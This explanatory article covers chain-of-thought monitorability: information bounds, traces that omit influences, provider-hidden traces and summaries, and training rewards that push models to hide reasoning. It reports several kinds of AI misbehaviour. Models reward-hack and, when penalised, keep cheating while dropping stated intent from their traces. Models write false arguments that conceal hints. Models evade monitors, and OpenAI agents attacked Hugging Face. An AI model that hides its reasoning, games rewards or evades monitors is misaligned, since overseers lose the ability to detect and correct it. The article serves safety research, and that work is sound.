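Here I(Q; T | x) is the mutual information between the property Q and the trace T, given the prompt x. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If the trace carries 0.02 nats (a unit of information) about the property, it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it carries none, it can't raise accuracy. The bound is uninformative once the information reaches 0.5 nats, because it then allows a gain of 100 points.

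A trace can shape the output and still be useless to the monitor. The information that it carries about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; T | x) = I(Q; T | x) + I(O; T | Q, x).

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. For example, a model might use its trace to choose between two sorting algorithms. That choice affects the code but doesn't necessarily reveal whether the code cheats on its tests.

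For someone choosing between the trace and the solution, a more useful comparison is with a monitor that already has the output. By the same reasoning, the trace can help an ideal monitor of that kind only if

I(Q; T | x, O) > 0,

which means that the trace carries information about the property that the prompt and output lack. In Anwar and colleagues' framework this quantity is zero, because they assume that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. Whether a program hard-codes the answers to its tests is a property of this kind, and an ideal monitor could see it in the code. A real monitor might miss it there and still notice the plan in the trace.

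With Young's hints, a model that follows a hint and a model that makes an honest mistake can both answer "B", so even an ideal monitor that sees only the answer couldn't tell them apart. The trace may show whether the model followed the hint.

Anwar and colleagues also attribute the shortfall of real monitors to two kinds of error. The "information gap" is a failure to work out from the trace what the model will do. "Elicitation error" is a failure to recognise the property even when the monitor knows what the model will do. If the monitor is a copy of the monitored model, the information gap is zero by construction. With current models, they expect most of the shortfall to come from elicitation error, which can occur when a misleading rationalisation in the trace distracts the monitor.

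### Influences that the trace also omits

In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither the thinking trace nor the final solution mentioned the hint. The model may not have needed its trace to answer these questions, so the hint could have influenced its answers without the model writing about it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces become monitorable when the task requires them.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hard classification problems. In one set, the model reads a patient's record and chooses among 10 thyroid conditions. The researchers removed one attribute at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it. If a model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, the attribute must have influenced at least a fifth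 of the correct answers. A judge model then checked how often the reasoning in the traces used the attribute, not counting traces that merely repeated it from the record.

They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without one. Of these cases, they kept those where the attribute raised the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason.

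The attribute might still have influenced the answer only at the end, after the reasoning in the trace. To test this, the researchers took traces that the model had written without the attribute, added the attribute to the prompt, and kept each trace fixed up to the point where the model had settled on an answer. The attribute then had only about 7% of its full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of its influence therefore came through the trace, even though the trace did not state it.

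This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the trace as a complete list of reasons, but it may not apply to complicated misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues studied harmless attributes in models of up to 31 billion parameters, and they expect traces to become monitorable when a property requires enough consecutive steps of reasoning about it. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without any such steps, but a plan to deceive a user over many actions may need them. Their score also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that listed every attribute as important would get full marks.

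### GPT-6 Astra

The evidence from 2025 may also be too favourable to newer models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. When the monitor had the full context, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

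OpenAI also warns that models of Astra's class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. In its tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so lower monitorability is not a sign that Astra misbehaves more, though it does make misbehaviour harder to detect.

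*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) discusses two proposed explanations. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing. Or Astra may have a looped architecture, which passes each token through the same layers several times and so allows more computation between written words. The news outlet Forkast presents such a design as fact, but Wang and colleagues describe it as speculation.

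Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation on Ouro, a family of small open models whose number of loops researchers can change. In one test, they presented the correct answer to a logic problem as a user's guess and told the model to conceal the guess's influence. Doubling the loops from four to eight cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8%. The score also fell on science and engineering questions, but five other kinds of task showed no consistent decline. They also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. If Astra uses loops, they may contribute to its lower scores, but these results give little reason to think loops are the whole explanation.

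## Provider summaries shown in place of the trace

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the thinking traces of the models they sell through their APIs and offer summaries instead. OpenAI's monitors can read GPT-6 Astra's traces, for example, but its customers can't. Customers are billed for the hidden reasoning, but to verify an answer they have only the final solution and perhaps a summary.

### What a customer receives

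The providers revise their rules often. The table follows OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of 22 November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking* as of 25 November, and Google's guide to Gemini's thinking as of 6 September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | No | No | No |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models, by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older ones | On request |
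| Who writes the summary | An unnamed "summarizer" | A different model from the one that did the reasoning | The guide does not say |
| Encrypted copy of the trace | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the conversation | Yes | Yes, with many responses |
| Charge for hidden tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The customer's program cannot read the encrypted copy, but sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reuse reasoning from earlier turns by default, and Anthropic's newer models also keep it. A model asked to check its own solution in the same conversation may therefore still have its trace in view. Starting a new conversation avoids this for customers who want the check done without the trace.

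Hidden reasoning can be most of what a customer pays for. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a June 2026 version of the same guide, gives an example response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden. Customers can at least use the count to see how much text the summary replaces. For instance, a 400-token summary of a 20,000-token trace is 2% of the trace's length.

Providers sometimes return no summary. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every thought step has an encrypted signature, but its summary may be empty. In a forum post, *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning summaries for ordinary requests, though streamed requests still seemed to return them. A verifier should treat an empty summary as missing data, because the model may still have reasoned at length.

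Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, QwQ, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Google's Gemma 4 on their own machines can read the whole trace. They can also edit the trace or reuse it with a different prompt, as Bürger and colleagues did, which a summary doesn't allow.

### Summaries that look like traces

Anthropic used to show more of Claude's thinking. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, describes an earlier rule under which Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking. Customers who wanted the full thinking from Claude 4 models had to contact their account team.

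In a forum thread, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, users tried to work out whether they were seeing the full trace or a summary. One quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger a summary and that users saw the rest in full. Others pointed out that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer said this. One user doubted that a summariser could keep up with text that appeared in real time. According to Anthropic's current guide, the visible text in the API is always a summary, and summaries can be streamed.

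The 5% rule could have distorted research. Hard problems tend to produce long traces, so a researcher who collected Claude 4's visible thinking may have had raw traces for the easy problems and summaries for many of the hard ones. Some users in the thread also took the readable text as a sign that Claude reasons more legibly than other models. If the text was a summary, its clarity may have come more from the summariser than from Claude's reasoning.

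### Why providers withhold traces

Anthropic says that summaries provide the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide that discusses o3 and o4-mini, gives "safety" as the reason for showing only summaries. OpenAI's current guide describes its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The concern is reasonable, since the smaller R1 models mentioned earlier were made by distillation.

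Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give another reason: traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, declines to recommend that developers publish traces. Publication would put developers under pressure to make traces presentable, and a tidied trace is less useful for monitoring. This is a good argument for summaries, because the provider can polish the summary without changing the trace.

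But these are mainly reasons against public release. An evaluator who reads a few hundred traces confidentially isn't collecting training data for a competitor, and would prefer unpolished ones. Davies and Bearman object that without the traces, outsiders can't reproduce a developer's scores for how readable, faithful and easy to monitor its model's reasoning is.

### Using a summary to check an answer

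Suppose a provider summarises model A's trace in the circle example as "I tried small cases, corrected an early guess, and found a general formula that gives 31." This gives a verifier the general approach but not the numbers it needs to check the recount. If the summary gave 14 as the number of regions added by the sixth point, the verifier couldn't tell whether model A had miscounted or the summariser had copied the number wrongly. Summarisers built for verification can also copy numbers wrongly, but their developers can check the summaries against the original text.

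Examples in the providers' documentation show how much the detail in summaries can vary, though they may not be typical. Anthropic's example summary, for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, includes all three divisions of the Euclidean algorithm, so a reader can check every step. OpenAI's example question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary's roughly 75 words are mostly about keeping the answer brief and whether to mention the charm of Paris, so a reader has nothing to check except the answer.

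Even a vague summary could help with model B, which recalled that the answer was 31. A reader who saw in the summary that the model had recalled a known puzzle would learn something about the source of the answer that isn't in the polished solution. Summaries may therefore be more useful for finding out how a model reached its answer than for checking whether its argument is valid.

Provider summaries may reveal what a model intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, reports that when models exploit flaws in their rewards or fall for malicious instructions, their traces often state this explicitly. A monitor could find such statements in a summary if the summariser kept them.

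If a summary mentions a leaked answer key, the trace probably did too, because a summariser is unlikely to invent one. A summary that doesn't mention a key is much weaker evidence that the trace didn't. In Young's experiments, 88% of the traces behind hinted wrong answers contained words associated with the hint. If a summariser kept 60% of those mentions and invented none, about three-quarters of the summaries without a mention would come from traces that had one. The 60% is hypothetical, since nobody has published the real figure for these providers. Anthropic also sometimes redacts parts of the reasoning for safety, and the customer gets an encrypted block instead.

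A verifier can also compare the summary's conclusion with the final answer, but many mismatches could be false alarms caused by errors in the summary. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B's trace and answer differed in correctness in only about 0.2% of unedited outputs. If a summariser misstated the trace's conclusion 1% of the time, those errors would cause about five out of six mismatches.

### How faithful the summaries are

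Direct comparisons of summaries with hidden traces are rare. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden reasoning about five times as long as the provider's summary, and describes one summary that kept remarks about formatting but none of the mathematics. Cutting repetition alone probably wouldn't shorten a trace that much, since DeltaBench's annotators judged only 27% of the reasoning in its traces redundant. However, those traces came from other models, and a summariser can also shorten a trace by wording things more briefly.

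Anthropic says summarisation preserves the key ideas, but its guide offers no measurements. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators of how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, but none measures the fidelity of summaries.

In theory, a summary can't tell an ideal monitor more than the trace does. Let S be the summary, and let x, T and Q again be the prompt, the trace and the property of interest. If the summariser works only from the prompt and the trace, then

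I(Q; S | x) ≤ I(Q; T | x).

A real monitor might still do better with the summary, because a weak model can fail to follow a long trace. Finding out how much a summary reduces monitoring ability therefore requires an experiment.

The experiment could use a single monitor on the same set of cases under three conditions: with the model's actions alone, with the actions and the summary, and with the actions and the raw trace. Here "actions" includes the final answer. If the monitor's scores are m_actions, m_summary and m_trace, the share of the trace's benefit that the summary preserves is

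(m_summary − m_actions) / (m_trace − m_actions).

For example, if a checker scored 0.40 with the final solution alone, 0.50 with the summary added and 0.80 with the full trace added, the summary would preserve a quarter of the trace's benefit (0.10 out of 0.40). This fraction is meaningful only if the trace improves the score.

Providers already run most of the comparisons needed to test how well monitors work with summaries. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report results for monitors that see only actions, only the trace, or both. Anthropic publishes comparisons of monitors with and without access to the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether models can carry out sabotage unnoticed. Each provider would only have to add a condition in which the monitor sees its summaries instead of the trace.

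A provider could test whether individual steps survive summarising, which monitoring scores would not show, by running its summariser on public traces in which experts have marked the errors, such as DeltaBench's, and publishing the results. Outsiders could count how many errors remained visible, how many the summariser had silently repaired or dropped, and how many new ones it had introduced. With 400 marked errors, the estimated share that remained visible would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The provider wouldn't have to release its own traces. Its summariser might handle those differently, but an evaluator with access to them could check a sample.

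### Evaluators who have read raw traces

At least one outside evaluator, the non-profit METR, has had access to raw traces. Developers shared traces from internal models with METR in a pilot risk assessment covering February and March 2026. Davies and Bearman cite this as a precedent, but they don't say what METR learned from the traces that it would have missed in summaries. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific goal of the assessment, which leaves the decision with the developer.

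Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders regular API access on clear terms. These could include governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. They also ask for details of each model's architecture, because a trace reveals less if the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why outside access could matter. OpenAI has said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. To test that claim, an outsider would need the agents' raw traces and the monitor itself, or one much like it. With only summaries, the outsider could test only what a monitor reading summaries would have caught.

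Even evaluators with raw traces may need help reading them. In a report on another case of agent misbehaviour, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume it did so because the originals were hard to follow. Since the report prints both, readers can check the interpretations against the originals, which they can't do with the summaries sold through the API.

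Monitoring can also fail with a raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies on three open-weight models. When the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones. When the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities, a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common category, even though it also had the reference answer.

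## What happens when the verdict is used as a training reward

When a developer trains the solver on the verifier's verdicts, the solver changes, and so does the text that the verifier reads next. This doesn't happen when the developer only uses the verifier to pick the best of 64 solutions.

When a verifier only picks from a solver's n attempts, a solution that the solver writes with probability p is picked with probability at most np, because the solver has to write it first. For example, if one solution in 10,000 is wrong but the verifier would accept it, such a solution is picked from 64 attempts at most 0.64% of the time. Training on the verdict has no such limit, because each round makes rewarded solutions more common in the next.

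A simple model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 40% of a solver's solutions are sound, 59% are plainly flawed, and 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the verifier always accepts them. The verifier accepts 90% of the sound solutions and 10% of the plainly flawed ones. The developer keeps the accepted solutions, retrains the solver until it produces the three kinds in the same proportions as the accepted set, and repeats the process.

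| Rounds of training | Sound | Plainly flawed | Persuasive but wrong | Verifier's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 59 | 1 | 43 |
| 1 | 84 | 14 | 2 | 79 |
| 5 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| 10 | 93 | 0 | 7 | 91 |
| 50 | 17 | 0 | 83 | 98 |

Training works well for the first few rounds. Persuasive but unsound solutions then displace sound ones because the verifier accepts them slightly more often. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that rate won't notice the problem. In practice, the solver can also learn to write better proofs, and the developer can stop training early or retrain the verifier.

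### Reward on the final solution

DeepSeekMath-V2's proof generator learned from a verifier's grades, and its olympiad results are evidence that rewarding the written argument can work. Heavy sampling and repeated checking also contributed to those results, so it's unclear how much the training reward added.

There are also signs of the persuasion problem. In a few of OpenAI's training runs, the final responses seemed written to fool the reward model. Kim and Lee's translator, trained in a prover-verifier game, learned to leave out the one addition that a reader needed.

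One defence is to keep training the verifier on the solver's latest output, so that its training data includes new tricks soon after they appear. Another is to have experts, or a verifier that is not used in training, re-examine a sample of accepted solutions. In the model above, the share of accepted solutions that experts would reject falls from 16% to about 3.5% after two rounds, then climbs to 84% by round 50. A developer who measured this share would know to stop training when it started to rise.

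### The case for rewarding the trace

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a basic training method gives every step the same credit. If a mistake at step 40 of a 100-step trace leads to a wrong answer, the 39 sound steps before it get no credit. In the circle example, if model A guesses 32, recounts and answers 31, training reinforces the wrong guess along with the recount. A process reward model (PRM) can reward each step separately, which gives the solver more information about what to change.

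Puduppully and colleagues pointed out that rewards for final answers don't require a valid derivation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns about training on traces but grants that it could make models reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

However, the solver learns from the scorer's quirks as well as its sound judgments. A PRM that follows first-error labels would penalize model A for writing 32. The model's trace might then look cleaner either because it had stopped guessing, which could make it worse at finding patterns, or because it was still guessing without writing the guesses down.

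ReasonFlux-PRM's alignment term gives a higher score to trace steps that resemble the final solution. This is a mild bias when a developer uses the term to choose among finished traces. As a training reward, it would encourage the solver to make its trace look like its solution. The trace would then contain fewer of the abandoned approaches and doubts that make it worth reading separately.

### When a penalty removes only the statement

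Models that exploit a flaw in their reward often write out the plan in their traces, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". An obvious response is to penalise the model when a monitor finds such statements in the trace.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made a monitor's verdict on the trace part of the reward. When they trained hard enough against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the trace. This was the first large demonstration of the effect.

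A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a coding task pays 1 if the tests pass, and the model loses 1 if the monitor flags its trace. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while cheating always passes. The monitor flags 95% of traces that state the plan to cheat and 10% of those that do not. The average rewards are then

- 0.20 for an honest attempt,
- 0.05 for cheating openly,
- 0.90 for cheating silently.

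The penalty gives open cheating a lower reward than honest work, as the developer intended, but silent cheating still gets four and a half times the reward of honest work. If the model ever cheats silently during training, the reward will strengthen that behaviour. To avoid this, the developer has to detect cheating from the model's actions or make cheating impossible.

A model can also learn to hide a shortcut even if its trace is never penalized. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. A PRM that rewarded plausible steps could have made this worse, since a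 false argument may look more like mathematics than "the hint says B" does.

Reading the trace can make the grader less accurate even before its verdict is used in training. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it also received the full traces, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison included or explain the drop. The result concerns one pair of closely related models, but it illustrates the risk that a solver trained on such verdicts would get a higher reward for writing whatever makes the grader less likely to flag it.

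### How a reward on the solution reaches the trace

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect it. Suppose the reward R depends only on the explanation G and the answer y. A basic reinforcement learning update still changes the model's weights in the direction

R(G, y) · [∇ log π(T | x) + ∇ log π(G, y | x, T)].

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. The first term in the brackets concerns the trace T. The grader never reads T, but its reward multiplies that term too, so traces that tend to lead to well-rewarded solutions become more common. If discussing a leaked answer key in the trace makes the solution more likely to mention the key, and the grader penalizes such mentions, training will make such traces rarer.

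The second route is through shared weights. The same network usually writes both the solution and the trace, so an update that makes the solution more polished can do the same to the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this route and a less direct one, in which human raters see the trace when they judge a response, and their reactions to the trace can influence a reward model that later grades responses alone.

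*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) is about how training on a model's output can spill over and obscure its reasoning. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also notes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that researchers have observed this spillover.

The formula suggests a remedy for each route. A developer can split the reward into one part for getting the task right and another for how the solution looks, then apply the second part only to the solution's tokens. This removes the second part from the first term, but the trace and the solution still share weights. Using separate models for the trace and the solution removes the shared weights, but the pressure through the first term remains if the trace model is still rewarded for how the solution looks. Blocking both routes requires both changes,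 which means training and running two models.

### Rewarding shorter traces

Developers have a financial reason to reward short traces. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several kinds of length penalty. One method puts a target length in the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it. Another adjusts the strength of the penalty during training based on the model's accuracy.

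*Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes an experiment that penalised only correct answers, by comparing each attempt's length with those of other attempts in its group. In its simplest form, such a rule gives a correct attempt of L tokens

1 − λ(L − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the group's mean length and standard deviation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a mean of 4,000 tokens, a standard deviation of 1,000 and λ = 0.1, a correct attempt earns 1.1 if it has 3,000 tokens and 0.9 if it has 5,000.

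The rule does not mention hints or intentions, but it can affect whether a trace reveals them. The news site NeuronFeed reports on a 2026 study that trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at different lengths. Shorter traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often than longer ones, though the hints influenced the answers at nearly the same rate. For the shortest traces, a monitor's detection rate fell by 20 percentage points to 49% for the 14B model and by 12 points to 48% for the 4B model.

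Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a shorter text has fewer places to mention anything. To account for this, the researchers randomly deleted sentences from full traces until they were as short as the compressed ones. Deleting half of a trace's sentences at random leaves at least one mention of a hint about 88% of the time if three sentences mention it, and half the time if only one does. The compressed traces still mentioned hints far less often than these shortened ones, so training had removed mentions of the hints at a higher rate than other text.

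The penalty encourages the model to drop whatever doesn't help it get the answer right, and saying where an idea came from rarely helps. The model may therefore omit the source without intending to conceal it, but the effect on a monitor is much the same.

The *Side effects* experiment trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and found more laziness and shortcuts, but no critically bad side effects. The two results are compatible, because a model's behaviour can stay much the same while its trace shows less of what influenced it.

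According to OpenAI, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more compute to run. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. A length penalty reduces the compute used for reasoning but gives up some of the monitorability that longer reasoning provides.

### Accidental training on traces

Two large developers have graded traces by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

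OpenAI found that some of its graders had also received traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's account of these incidents, reports no clear reduction in monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on traces would make them less useful.

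OpenAI found that access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then deliberately trained models on their traces, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

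Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, but shows how a rare effect could escape these tests. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while everything else in its traces stayed the same. Since 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 in a million attempts, comparisons of average scores would be unlikely to reveal it. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

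The review gives about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise raise about deploying the models. Even if the accident did suppress such mentions, according to the review, a monitor should still catch most harmful actions, because the trace would probably reveal them. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

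OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so later models could also pick up a habit of leaving things out. A reader of the review adds that fine-tuning on traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the traces came from a model that was easy to monitor.

### Should developers reward traces at all?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also suggests adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and it wants a live monitor that can alert staff and pause a run.

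Under these rules, a grader has to judge cheating from what the model did. A monitor can still read the trace, but its verdict goes to people who investigate and isn't part of the reward. If developers repeatedly change the training environment or discard a run after the monitor flags it, they still favour runs that the monitor doesn't flag. This selection pressure is weaker than a reward on every attempt. By the limit on selection given earlier, keeping the best of ten independent runs can make a run of silent cheating at most ten times as likely.

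OpenAI's rule would prevent a developer from using ReasonFlux-PRM to score traces during reinforcement learning. This is a drawback in mathematics, where feedback on each step could help and traces often contain nothing to hide. The strongest evidence against rewarding traces also concerns penalties on stated intentions, which a mathematics PRM is not meant to judge.

A mathematics process reward model (PRM) could accidentally penalize a solver for admitting that it copied the answer. "The answer key says 31" is not a valid step in a derivation, so a good PRM should give it a low score. The solver could earn more reward by deleting the sentence and still copying the answer. Researchers could test for this by planting hints during training and comparing a solver trained with a PRM to one rewarded only for its final answer. If both solvers followed the hints equally often but the PRM-trained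 solver mentioned them less, the PRM would have caused the omission.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that a dramatic improvement in a model's alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability, and it does not call for a permanent ban. It also suggests that a developer could return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, which requires measuring monitorability regularly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

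Keeping graders away from traces may not be enough to preserve monitorability. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

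Earlier work had suggested the opposite. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes CoT-Control, a test of whether models can follow instructions about their traces, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time in traces of 10,000 characters, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut this kind of control by more than a factor of ten. The effect may depend on the kind of reinforcement learning. Inc. Russia also reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor, so control is an imperfect sign of danger.

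A low score on CoT-Control is only weak evidence that a model won't learn to hide its reasoning when its traces are penalised. The test measures what a model does when prompted, but training can reinforce a rare trace that leaves out the penalised reasoning until such traces become common.

It may also be possible to reward traces for revealing more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so there is none for the model to fool. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose traces had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

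Their reward is for information about the output in general, but a monitor usually checks for one property of it. In the notation Anwar and colleagues used earlier, the reward could increase I(O; T | x) without increasing I(Q; T | x). For example, a trace could reveal which sorting algorithm the solution uses but not that the solution cheats. The reward also does nothing to make the steps valid, since a trace can accurately predict a wrong solution.
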